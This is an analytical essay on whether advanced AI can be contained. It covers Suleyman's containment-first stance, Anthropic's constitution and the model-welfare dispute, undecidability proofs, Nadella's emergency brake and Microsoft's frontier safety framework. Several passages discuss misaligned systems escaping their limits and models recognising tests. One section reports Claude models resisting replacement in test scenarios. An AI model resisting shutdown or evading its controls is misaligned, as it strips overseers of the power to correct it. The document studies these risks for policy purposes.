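Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a system is misaligned, and a one in ten chance that a misaligned system escapes its limits. The risk is then one in a hundred, ten times lower than with alignment work alone. But the second probability applies to a system that is trying to escape, so tests on a cooperative model will underestimate it. It also rises with capability. Once a system can defeat any limit that people set, the second probability is 1, and the risk is back to one in ten. Better limits therefore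 help a lot while systems are roughly as capable as the people guarding them, but may help very little against a far more capable one.

Limits also protect against misuse that alignment can't prevent. Suleyman's definition of containing includes "secure", and someone who steals the weights of a well-behaved model can retrain it to behave badly. Even a developer who had completely solved alignment would therefore need to keep the weights safe.

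"Containment first" is good advice for systems that people can still outmatch, but Suleyman gave it as advice about superintelligence, where it is weakest. His sentence from November 2026 fits superintelligence better, because the safety of such a system would depend mostly on its aims. But nobody can test the values of a model that does not exist yet, so before building one, a company has to judge from smaller models whether it will be able to align it. If his rule requires certainty, a company has to stop now. Suleyman has said that Microsoft needs to train frontier models of all scales, so it clearly does not read the rule that way. The rule must then allow some doubt, and he has not said how much.

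### Those who would not build it yet

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think neither control nor alignment will be ready in time. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so nobody really chooses the goals a system ends up with. They expect a superintelligence with the wrong goals to overcome any obstacle people put in its way.

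Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that containment gives developers several attempts. They accept that engineers can learn from failures in weak systems, but argue that the lessons must work the first time on a system strong enough to kill everyone, in conditions that no earlier test reproduced. They therefore want an international halt, with governments monitoring large collections of advanced chips.

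Much of this depends on how abruptly dangerous abilities arrive. If each generation of models is only slightly more capable than the last, tests on one generation are fairly good evidence about the next, and developers may notice that limits are failing while they can still repair them. The tests are much less useful if abilities jump or if models hide them. Irving's doubts about the transition beyond human level suggest that nobody should assume abilities will grow gradually and show up in tests.

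The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, requires less agreement about how things would go wrong. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Suleyman also says that companies should stop if they can't align a system, but he would let a company continue until it concludes that the system is unsafe, whereas the Statement would forbid development until scientists agree that it is safe. Because the evidence is currently unclear, Suleyman's rule would allow development that the Statement would prohibit. The Statement also takes the decision away from the company, although it does not explain how anyone would establish that a consensus exists.

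Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something between the two. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards required before each step up. This resembles what Bostrom called stunting, since it limits the system's ability instead of relying only on barriers around it. Developers would not have to solve containment or alignment for every future system at once. They would need safeguards good enough for the next step, though they would still have to measure how large that step was.

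International Business Times reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers a stop or pause "infeasible" but wants companies to slow down enough to develop AI safely. In an essay published on the day of Suleyman's interview, Amodei wrote that people can make the risks very small but never precisely zero. He therefore treats safety as a matter of degree, whereas Suleyman's sentence allows only two options, aligning AI or not building it.

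### Anthropic's reliance on character

Anthropic puts more weight than Suleyman does on a model's character. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, a long document used in training that sets out the values and behaviour it wants from the model. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* quotes passages that encourage Claude to regard these values "as its own" and to hold them "not from a place of pressure or fear". Anthropic reasons that nobody can write a rule for every situation, and that a model which has learned only to obey rules may behave badly in situations they don't cover. It hopes that a model with good judgement will behave well in those too.

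Anthropic trains the model as well as instructing it, which is a long way from "asking nicely". In its constitution, the company also asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other values for now, because training may have gone wrong without either Anthropic or Claude noticing. Claude's acceptance of oversight should let people correct its ethics if they turn out to be faulty. If it stops accepting oversight, its ethics should still keep it from doing much harm.

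The weakness of Anthropic's approach is that both safeguards come from the same training, so a fault in that training could damage both. A model can also learn to describe a good character without having one. Containment at least adds a different kind of safeguard. But if the limits on a very capable system hold only while it is willing to respect them, developers have to try to make it willing. Anthropic is working on this part of the problem, which would remain after containment had failed.

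### The dispute over model welfare

Suleyman's main objection to Anthropic is what it teaches Claude about itself. The disagreement goes back to at least August 2025, when he was warning about "seemingly conscious AI", meaning systems that appear to have feelings whether or not they do. Fortune (2025) reported that he called their arrival "inevitable and unwelcome". The neuroscientist Anil Seth agreed that companies should avoid such systems but thought they were not inevitable, since companies decide how to design them. Anthropic had hired Kyle Fish in 2024 to investigate whether AI models could matter morally and how it might protect them if they did.

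By September 2026 Suleyman was himself blaming a design decision. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) objects to passages in which Anthropic says it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally. He calls the reasoning circular because Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution that describes its moral status as uncertain, Claude then expresses that uncertainty, and people take this as a sign that it may have moral status. He also complains that the constitution encourages human-like qualities, so that Claude seems to have a self with its own wishes and well-being.

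His other objection is that consciousness probably evolved to help organisms stay alive, and a language model has no body to keep alive, so it lacks what conscious experience seems to come from.

The charge of circularity is strong. Claude's statements about its feelings are poor evidence when its training encourages them. But denials from a model that has learned to deny having feelings would be no better. Dastin (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness* that Suleyman's remedy is to remove all speculation about consciousness from training documents. That would make a spontaneous claim only somewhat more informative, because models also learn from an enormous amount of text in which people describe their feelings.

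The biological argument supports a weaker conclusion than Suleyman draws from it. He concedes that the science of consciousness is not settled, yet he opens the essay by stating that AIs are not conscious. *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* (Naaman and Pasquale, 2026) argues that no test can settle the matter by itself, because people always have to interpret the result. The paper criticizes the campaign for AI welfare, but its argument also counts against Suleyman's certainty.

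He told Dastin that people will find Claude much harder to control or switch off if it has learned that its own welfare may matter. A system that had learned to think of itself as a being with rights might regard its isolation as imprisonment and act on that belief. This could happen whether or not the system felt anything, so the claim does not depend on who is right about consciousness.

Suleyman particularly dislikes a passage in which Anthropic says it wants Claude to feel free to refuse to help Anthropic, as a "conscientious objector". Constantin (2026) writes in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* that he considers the term heavily loaded. Refusing is different from escaping, because a company can still switch off a model that refuses to work. The constitution allows Claude to decline a task openly but not to deceive its developers or resist being shut down. Suleyman's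 worry is still reasonable, because only training keeps the model from going further than a refusal.

But the argument is hard to reconcile with Suleyman's January post. If a model's ideas about itself can make it impossible to control, the limits around it were never sufficient, and developers need to get its attitudes right before they can rely on containment. In September he was in effect defending a view about alignment. TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* reports that he also told the BBC that companies should not design AIs to set their own goals or acquire money and other assets. Some of these demands are closer to containment, since a developer can, for example, deny a system a bank account regardless of what it believes about its rights.

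The first argument for Anthropic's side is moral. The company thinks the chance that Claude has interests is high enough to justify caution, and many precautions have little downside. In February 2026 it interviewed a retired model, Claude Opus 3, about its preferences, then set up a blog for it. More recently it banned abusive behaviour towards its models. Suleyman replies that welfare measures have a significant downside if they make AI harder to control. That objection applies much more to the text Anthropic trains Claude on than to a rule for customers.

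Anthropic also has a safety argument. In test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced, and the company gave this as one reason for its November 2025 promise to preserve the weights of its publicly released models. It hoped that models would have less reason to resist retirement if it was less threatening. Suleyman, by contrast, expects a model treated as though it had interests to defend them. Researchers could compare the two predictions by training two copies of a model, one with the passages on moral status and one without, and counting how often each resists shutdown in a simulation that neither recognises as a test.

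A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, raised another difficulty under *Mustafa Suleyman's seemingly conscious AI post*. If an AI made a serious and sustained case that it was conscious, the commenter would treat it as a major safety alarm, but developers who had trained their systems never to say such things would miss it. In an essay on 1 November 2026, Suleyman demanded that anyone with evidence of a conscious AI disclose it to the public immediately, according to *微软AI负责人警告* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). But developers who had trained a model to stay silent on the subject would be less likely to notice such evidence, and so less likely to disclose it.

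Microsoft has a commercial interest in the dispute. It has invested in Anthropic and pays for its models, and Constantin notes that in June 2026 Suleyman said Microsoft wanted to "eliminate" that expense. Suleyman's essay still credits Anthropic with "seriousness and good faith".

The two sides moved closer in November, after Axios reported that many people inside Anthropic favoured handing some of humanity's decisions to superintelligent AI. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called giving AI the power to govern "a terrible idea" and accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control for commercial and political gain. Suleyman agreed with Amodei's criticism of the slogans. Amodei also wrote that companies may need limits on letting AI build the next AI systems too autonomously. A year earlier, Suleyman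 had said that Microsoft was pursuing recursive self-improvement, which is close to what Amodei said may need limits.

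## Can a system more capable than its makers be contained?

A company can show that a system can be contained only if engineers know how to build limits that hold. AI company leaders have proposed several kinds of limits, and nearly all make a system safer by removing something that makes it useful.

### Six kinds of limit

Isolation keeps a system away from other computers, so it cannot act on the outside world or copy itself elsewhere. Total isolation makes a system useless, so researchers have looked for milder forms. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions a proposal to let a superintelligence answer only yes or no. A doctor could ask such a system whether a patient has lymphoma, but it could not suggest a disease she had not thought of.

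Most systems need more contact with the world than this, so engineers restrict their permissions instead. They decide which files a system may open, which programs it may run and how much money it may spend. If the system makes a mistake or an attacker takes control of it, these permissions limit the damage it can do. A person then has to do or approve everything else.

In November 2025 Suleyman also told the news site Semafor that humanist superintelligence must not be allowed to have total autonomy, improve itself or set its own goals, according to Briefly's *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first*. A ban on self-improvement keeps a system close to the version that engineers tested, but it gives up a major source of better performance. Suleyman has confirmed to Axios that Microsoft is itself pursuing self-improvement. The ban is consistent with that only if he meant that AI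 may help Microsoft's staff build the next model, but no finished model may alter itself.

The ban on setting goals should keep a system from pursuing aims that nobody gave it. But every long task contains smaller goals that nobody spelled out. If a hospital tells a system to shorten its waiting list, the system has to decide whether to look first at cancelled appointments or at staffing. Under a strict ban, people would have to plan every step themselves. A looser ban would need a definition of which goals count as the system's own.

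A reliable way to stop a system limits how long a failure can last. Keeping it ready takes little beyond having someone on duty. But stopping the system partway through a task can do harm, for example if it has moved only half of a hospital's patient records to a new database.

Finally, developers can limit a system to one domain to keep it from having dangerous abilities it doesn't need. But it then can't help with problems that cross domains, such as planning for an epidemic, which takes knowledge of virology, transport and politics.

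Microsoft's earlier agreement with OpenAI capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. Suleyman called this "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. The cap was a business term rather than a safety measure, but it set a definite threshold, which most of the proposed safety limits lack.

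Suleyman told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that developers would have to give up some capability to keep people in control. He called this a "very tough tradeoff" because humanity had never had to make it before.

### A hospital assistant, one permission at a time

Suppose a hospital pharmacy installs an AI assistant on an isolated computer to answer pharmacists' questions about drugs. It works like a good reference book, and the worst it can do is give bad advice to a pharmacist, who may notice the mistake. The hospital then gives it one new permission after another.

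| New permission | What the hospital gains | What can now go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read patient records | The assistant checks each prescription against the patient's allergies | It can show confidential records to the wrong member of staff |
| Use the internet | It knows about this morning's safety warnings | Records can leave the hospital, and false information can come in |
| Order from suppliers | The pharmacy rarely runs out of drugs | It can waste money or leave a ward without insulin |
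| Change prescriptions without approval | It corrects a dangerous dose at three in the morning | A wrong dose can reach a patient before anyone has looked at it |
| Rewrite its own code | It learns from its mistakes | Earlier tests no longer describe the system in use |

Some of these risks arise only when the hospital combines permissions. For example, an assistant can leak confidential records to outsiders only if it has access to both the records and the internet. The five permissions in the table form ten pairs, so the hospital has much more to check than each row alone. Dropping the pharmacist's approval saves the most time, but it also removes the check that caught the widest range of mistakes.

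A more capable assistant would do more useful work with each permission the hospital gave it, but could also do more harm. The hospital therefore has the strongest reason to loosen the limits on the system that most needs them.

### Why no test can recognise every harmful program

The hospital could avoid this dilemma if it had a test that blocked every harmful action and no harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that nobody can write such a test for all programs.

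They call a machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting whenever its program would harm people and allows it to act otherwise. This definition is much narrower than Suleyman's, which includes laws and treaties, but it is also more demanding, because the strategy must never allow a harmful action or block a harmless one.

Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this for every program. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. The program would run forever if it was predicted to stop, and stop if it was predicted to run forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so the procedure cannot exist.

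The argument about harm goes as follows:

1. Assume that somebody has written a perfect test called Harm. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program on that input would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T runs sealed off from the world, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something that is certain to harm people.
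4. HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
5. Apply the test to HaltHarm, without running HaltHarm. The result reveals whether T stops.

In symbols:

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T halts on I

Because T can be any program and I any input, a perfect test for harm would also solve the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, so no such test can exist.

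Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program a computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world. Containing it perfectly would require the ability to judge every possible program.

Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem extends the result to other properties of what programs do. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude from it that no general test for superintelligence exists either, so people may not know when it has arrived. That would make it hard to tell when a promise that applies only to superintelligent systems has taken effect.

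Even tiny programs can be very hard to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before they stop. The record holder among programs with five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps, and when they wrote, nobody knew whether about 40 other programs of that size would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof. Turing had shown that no general method can determine whether a program will stop, so the participants used a collection of special methods, some devised for a single program.

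### What the proof leaves open

Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) made much the same point about AI soon after the proof appeared. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts that no procedure can judge every possible program, but notes that developers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have even proved that an operating system does what its designers specified.

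Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this, writing that such proofs work only for very restricted programs and inputs, such as train scheduling, whereas a machine that helped with epidemics or poverty would need the state of the world as input. CSER replied that developers could build even a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also follow any program in principle, but people choose what to work out for reasons that others can often understand.

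CSER is right about the logic. The proof applies just as well to an ordinary laptop, which can also run any program, and Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people use smartphones every day without proof that they are safe. The argument doesn't depend on the system being more capable than its makers. A more capable system may find gaps in its limits that the engineers missed, but that is a separate, practical problem. CSER doesn't claim to have solved it, and accepts that the unintended consequences of complex programs could be a great source of risk.

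A developer can also work within the theorem's limits by refusing to release anything that nobody has proved safe. The test then has three possible results (safe, harmful and undecided), and the developer treats "undecided" like "harmful". Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the proof, called the containment algorithm in effect "unusable", according to the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. That is true of an algorithm that must give the right answer every time. A cautious developer can instead set a deadline and keep the system contained if nobody has proved it safe by then.

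Some safe systems will never be released under the rule, because no test can perfectly separate safe systems from harmful ones. The rule would refuse fewer safe systems if developers started with components they had proved safe and combined them only in ways that preserved the proof. Today's large models are not built this way, because training produces billions or trillions of numbers that no engineer chose individually. Nobody has defined "harms people" precisely enough to prove that a model won't do it. A rule that demanded mathematical proof would therefore in effect ban such models for now.

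In his 2025 essay, Suleyman called for "provable, robust containment". If he meant mathematical proof, Microsoft could not release its own models either, so he presumably meant strong evidence from tests. Such evidence always leaves some chance of error. Alfonseca and colleagues say that in the best case this chance could be made arbitrarily small, but never zero. Developers would then have to decide what chance of error is acceptable, and it would be lower for an engineered pandemic than for a wrong appointment time.

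Engineers can enforce some limits without predicting what a program will do. A computer with no network connection stays offline whichever program it runs, and engineers can check the connection without understanding the program. The theorem does not affect these limits, but they reduce a system's usefulness the most.

### The case for narrow systems

Suleyman hopes that narrow systems will lessen this drawback. He wrote in the essay that humanist superintelligence, in the form of a series of such systems, could bring almost all the benefits of AI without the most extreme risks.

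Narrow systems would plausibly be easier to contain. A system that knows only about medicine cannot plan a cyberattack, and it has fewer abilities for testers to examine. AlphaFold is narrow in this sense. Google DeepMind built it to predict the shapes of proteins, and it cannot hold a conversation or write a program.

Suleyman's main example was Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which Suleyman co-wrote, tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system begins with two or three sentences about a patient. At each turn it can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only when the system asks for it. If the journal did not report a result, the gatekeeper makes up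 a plausible one, so that missing results do not reveal which tests matter. Another model then grades the diagnosis.

MAI-DxO uses a single language model to play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, and another chooses tests. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful spending, and the last checks the panel's work for errors. In the most accurate version, several panels work on the case separately, and another panel picks the final diagnosis.

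That version diagnosed 85.5 per cent of the cases correctly. Twenty-one doctors from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, averaged 19.9 per cent on the 56 most recent cases. But all the doctors were generalists, who might normally refer such patients to a specialist. The researchers also told them not to use search engines or other outside sources, because the original cases are online. None of the cases involved a healthy patient, so the study could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease in a healthy person.

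Suleyman overstated the result when he wrote in his essay that human doctors "max out at about 20%" and need many more expensive tests. The doctors averaged 20 per cent, and the best reached 41 per cent. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO also spent $7,184 per case, more than twice the doctors' $2,963. A cheaper version beat the doctors on both accuracy and cost, with 79.9 per cent at about $2,400.

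The most important detail for containment is that MAI-DxO is a set of instructions and procedures around a general-purpose model, in this case OpenAI's o3. Without the panel of doctors, o3 scored 78.6 per cent, so most of the skill came from the general model. Nori and colleagues attribute the high scores to breadth, since the best models combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth. The study shows that a narrow product built on a general model can be very good at diagnosis, but leaves open whether a narrow model can be.

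A narrow product gives some protection. The software around the model accepts only questions, test orders and a diagnosis, so a hospital that used MAI-DxO would not be giving it access to anything else. But this restricts only the model's permissions and leaves its other abilities intact, so someone who stole the weights would have a general model.

### Microsoft's general models

Microsoft AI has since built general models of its own. At Microsoft's Build conference in 2026, its Superintelligence Team released seven models, starting with MAI Thinking 1 (Microsoft, 2026). *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports a score of 97 per cent on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and results level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test. Microsoft AI hopes the model's intelligence will "generalize to other domains over time", which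 is nearly the opposite of limiting a model to particular domains.

In October 2026 Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, a general model with 2.8 trillion parameters that has completed only the first stage of training. Suleyman told employees that it performed better than the equivalent model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the computing power to train, according to *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

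These models do not strictly break Suleyman's promise, which was about superintelligence. He could also say that Microsoft builds general models to turn them into narrow products, much as it built its diagnostic system around OpenAI's o3. But then the narrow design would protect only against harm from the products, and Microsoft would still have to contain the general model on its own computers.

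The word "domain" also doesn't fit everything in the essay. Along with medicine and clean energy, Suleyman listed an AI companion that would help everyone learn, work and feel supported, which would need to know about almost anything a person might bring up.

Microsoft also sells specialised models for uses such as images, speech and computer security. One of them, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a security benchmark at less than 2 per cent of the cost per task, according to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). Microsoft offers it for defence, but the example shows a gap in the case for narrow systems. Narrowing a system makes it safer only if what it can still do is fairly harmless. Banks and hospitals would have good reason to fear even a model that could only find flaws in software.

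It is harder to say whether Microsoft has kept to limited autonomy, because Suleyman has not stated a limit that its products could be checked against. The same announcement promised prices that let customers "run agents 24-7 doing real engineering work", and The Decoder (2026) describes Scout, an always-on Microsoft agent that schedules and prepares meetings. An agent's permissions matter more than its running hours, since an agent that can only move meetings is fairly harmless even if it never stops.

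He also acknowledges that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster. Albergotti sees a commercial reason why Microsoft might accept limits anyway. He writes that its business customers aren't asking for superintelligence and would be happy with average intelligence that was extremely reliable, and if he is right, they will pay for some containment.

### Nadella's emergency brake

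Suleyman's superior, Satya Nadella, addressed containment from the customer's side on 10 October 2026. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) argued that companies should treat AI models like powerful insiders with access to important systems. An insider need not be malicious to make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. Companies already know how to manage this risk by checking people's identity, giving them only the access they need and recording what they do.

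Nadella repeated the argument in Sydney in November, saying that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, according to *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026). Neely, who advises companies, compares an agent to a brilliant analyst, who doesn't get signing rights on the company's treasury account because being able to do something doesn't give a person the authority to do it.

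Nadella wants the controls to be outside the model. He bases this on a 1970s computer security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. He says companies should assume from the start that something has gone wrong with the model and contain it accordingly. He compares containment to an emergency brake, with which an authorised person can always pause the model or shut it down mid-task. He also wants companies to test the whole system continuously and never to rely solely on a model's evaluation of its own work.

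This approach largely avoids the halting problem. A company that assumes the model may be harmful does not have to predict whether it is. It has to verify the controls instead, which engineers can keep small and simple enough to prove things about. Nadella says he is "setting aside the hard problem of alignment", so he also doesn't need to know what the model values.

The comparison with employees is weaker on speed and numbers. A dishonest clerk may need months to steal a large sum, and colleagues may notice in the meantime. A company can run thousands of copies of an agent, each acting faster than a person can read. The brake helps only if someone sees the problem in time. Permissions also don't prevent harm that an agent can do within them. For example, the hospital assistant that is allowed to change prescriptions could prescribe a fatal dose without any further access.

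People therefore need to see what a model is doing and why, which is becoming harder as models grow more capable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and Nadella calls access to this reasoning "non-negotiable". He also warns that the reasoning is not dependable, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's account of itself consistently faithful. Monitoring models with other models helps, he writes, but can leave a company with one black box monitoring another. Suleyman had told Albergotti that people must be able to control models in language they understand, instead of the lists of numbers that models use internally.

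In addition to outside controls, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct in September 2026 that bars its own models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The brake is more likely to work if the model accepts shutdown, but Nadella's design is meant to work even if it does not. He concedes that more advanced models will need more advanced containment technology, which the industry has yet to standardise.

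Nadella's principles apply to models already in use at a company. He writes that a model provider's assurances do not relieve the company of responsibility for what the model does. Suleyman's release condition instead puts the burden of proof on the developer. A company that follows Nadella's principles has to plan for the possibility that the developer's evidence is wrong.

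## Have companies written containment into their release rules?

Sixteen AI companies, including Microsoft, made promises similar to the release condition at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company agreed to publish a frontier safety framework and define the point at which a severe risk from its models would become intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below that point, it would not develop or deploy the model. The commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds.

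Four more companies joined later. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Inflection, which Suleyman had left two months before the summit, made the commitments but is not among the twelve.

### Microsoft's framework, step by step

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* dates from February 2025, and the company revised it a year later. It covers frontier models that Microsoft develops and other companies' models that it retrains heavily. It tracks five abilities: helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, attacking computer systems, working autonomously, escaping human control, and manipulating people on a large scale. The procedure has six steps:

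1. In the screening, staff run benchmarks (standard tests) of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. They do this several times during training, again before deployment, and at least every six months. They use only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70 per cent, because a test that every strong model passes cannot show which one has pulled ahead.
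2. Any model with frontier-level results gets a deeper assessment, in which testers look for the tracked abilities directly. They try to bring out everything the model can do, for example by retraining it, giving it tools or running several copies together. Experts who are independent of the development team decide whether to involve outsiders.
3. The testers rate the model low, medium, high or critical for each ability. Microsoft may deploy a model rated low or medium with ordinary safeguards.
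4. If a rating is high or critical, staff add protections. They may train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor customers for abuse, or release the model to a few trusted users first. They then test it again, and the rating has to come down to low or medium.
5. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, receive the results with a recommendation. It must argue that the risk is now low or medium, that the benefits outweigh what risk remains, and that the safeguards allow a secure release. The officers make the final decision.
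6. If Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it promises to pause development and deployment until it can.

For weapons and hacking, this is a fairly complete working rule, with a described threshold, someone to apply it and a consequence. The imaginary hacking model from the beginning fits Microsoft's description of a high cyber risk well. Such a model would meaningfully help someone of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks, for instance by finding new chains of flaws. To sell it generally, Microsoft would have to restrict it until such a person got little more from it than partial help with phishing and other low-level attacks.

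But Microsoft itself writes the thresholds, rates the models, chooses the outside testers and approves the release. The framework also provides for internal audit and board oversight, which may catch a careless decision, but the auditors and directors have a duty to the same company.

The ratings may also depend on what other developers have released, because testers may consider how much a model adds to tools people already have, including open-weight models. This is a reasonable way to estimate additional harm, since someone who can download an equivalent model gains little by stealing Microsoft's. It also means that a model rated high in January could be rated medium in June without having become any safer.

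### No threshold for loss of control

Microsoft added loss of control to the abilities it tracks when it revised its rules in February 2026, three months after Suleyman's essay on humanist superintelligence. It defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control by adapting, deceiving people or reinforcing itself. Because people cannot contain a model with this ability, a threshold for it would be the closest thing in Microsoft's rules to what Suleyman demands.

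Microsoft describes low, medium, high and critical levels for weapons, hacking and autonomy in an appendix. It has no such levels for loss of control, and writes only that it is researching how to evaluate the risk before deployment and how to set "appropriate risk acceptance criteria". The entry on manipulation is almost identical.

Testers therefore have no descriptions to compare a model with when they rate it for loss of control. Microsoft's promise to pause still applies, since it covers any risk the company cannot mitigate, but nobody has said which result would show such a risk. A cautious executive and an optimistic one could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence and both comply with the framework.

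The omission has a reasonable defence. Nobody yet has a dependable test for loss of control, partly because models can recognise tests and behave well in them, and an arbitrary threshold might create false confidence. Still, Microsoft could adopt a crude rule while it looks for a better one, such as refusing to deploy any model that gets out of a standard isolated computer even once in a thousand attempts. A model could pass and still be dangerous, but a failure would require Microsoft to withhold the model, and outsiders could see whether it did.

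Legislators had at least some influence on the revision. According to its change log, the revision followed a European code of practice and new laws in California and New York, and the changes include the two new abilities. Suleyman's campaign may also have influenced it, but the framework doesn't mention the campaign and never uses the word "containment".

The framework's levels for "advanced autonomy" cover one of the three abilities he singled out in 2025, acting autonomously. They also partly cover a second, self-improvement, because a model reaches the critical level if it can fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour. No level describes a model with the third ability, setting its own goals.

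### A model that works for days

Microsoft's framework rates a model's autonomy as low if it can manage a small number of basic tasks that take a person less than an hour. Autonomy is medium if the model can do a few hours of work, with a person stepping in when something complicated goes wrong. It is high if the model can complete several days' worth of varied work and correct complicated errors itself. If Microsoft trained a model that could move a hospital's appointment system to a new database without help, a job that would take a person most of a week and involve repairing complicated errors, the model would rate high, provided it could do other long jobs equally well.

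When a model gets a high rating, Microsoft must first tighten security by encrypting the weights, limiting who can access them and having testers try to steal them. This should be enough to stop most criminal groups and insiders. These measures don't make the model less useful to the hospital.

The next requirement, lowering the rating to medium, is harder to meet. A model can refuse requests to design weapons without most customers noticing, but when the dangerous ability is autonomy, it is also what the customer is paying for. Microsoft could add software that stops the model every few hours until a person approves continuing. The product would then fit the medium description fairly well, but the hospital could no longer leave it to work over a weekend.

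Microsoft might prefer to let the model run for days and watch it closely, but the framework is unclear about whether this is allowed. One sentence requires protections to keep the model's "risk level" at low or medium, which good monitoring might achieve. Another says that staff will test the model again to ensure that its "capabilities" are rated low or medium, and monitoring doesn't change what a model can do. The stricter reading, which limits capabilities, would rule out the agents that Microsoft advertises as doing engineering work around the clock, unless they need more human help than the advertisement suggests.

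The executive officers then decide. They have to weigh the benefits against the remaining risk, and the benefits include sales.

Microsoft's own engineers could use the model before any of this happened. Screening begins during training, so the company should know early what the model can do. The officers approve deployment, but the framework describes no comparable approval for internal use. This matters most at the critical level, because a model that can automate AI research is especially valuable to an AI company. Microsoft could train the version it sells to refuse such work, which would lower that version's rating, while its own staff used the unrestricted model to build the next one. Only the promise to pause development could prevent this, and someone would first have to conclude that the risk couldn't be mitigated.

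### The draft code of conduct

Microsoft has been more specific about how a controllable model should behave. On 14 September 2026, it published a draft code of conduct for public comment in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). The draft forbids models to resist shutdown. That month, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, in the trade publication THE Journal, reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must also fail at a task rather than work around the rules. If the hospital's model lacked permission to open the old database, it would have to report that it could not finish, even if it had come across a password that worked.

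Microsoft would have to train the model to follow these rules, so they are a form of alignment, but Nadella's emergency brake is not supposed to depend on them.

The code could still become part of a release condition. Testers could tell a model in a simulation that they were about to shut it down, count how often it resisted, and recommend against release if the rate exceeded a set limit. The hard part would be choosing the limit. A limit of zero is attractive for shutdown, but no finite number of tests can prove that a model never resists.

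As of September, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so the models it had released by then, including MAI Thinking 1, were trained without it. Microsoft planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

### What became of Anthropic's "containment measures"

Anthropic wrote the word "containment" into its rules in September 2023, the same month *The Coming Wave* appeared. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) separated two kinds of risk. Deployment risks come from people using a model. Containment risks come from possessing one, because someone might steal the weights or the model might escape while staff were using it. Containment measures determined when Anthropic could safely train a model, and deployment measures determined when it could let people use one.

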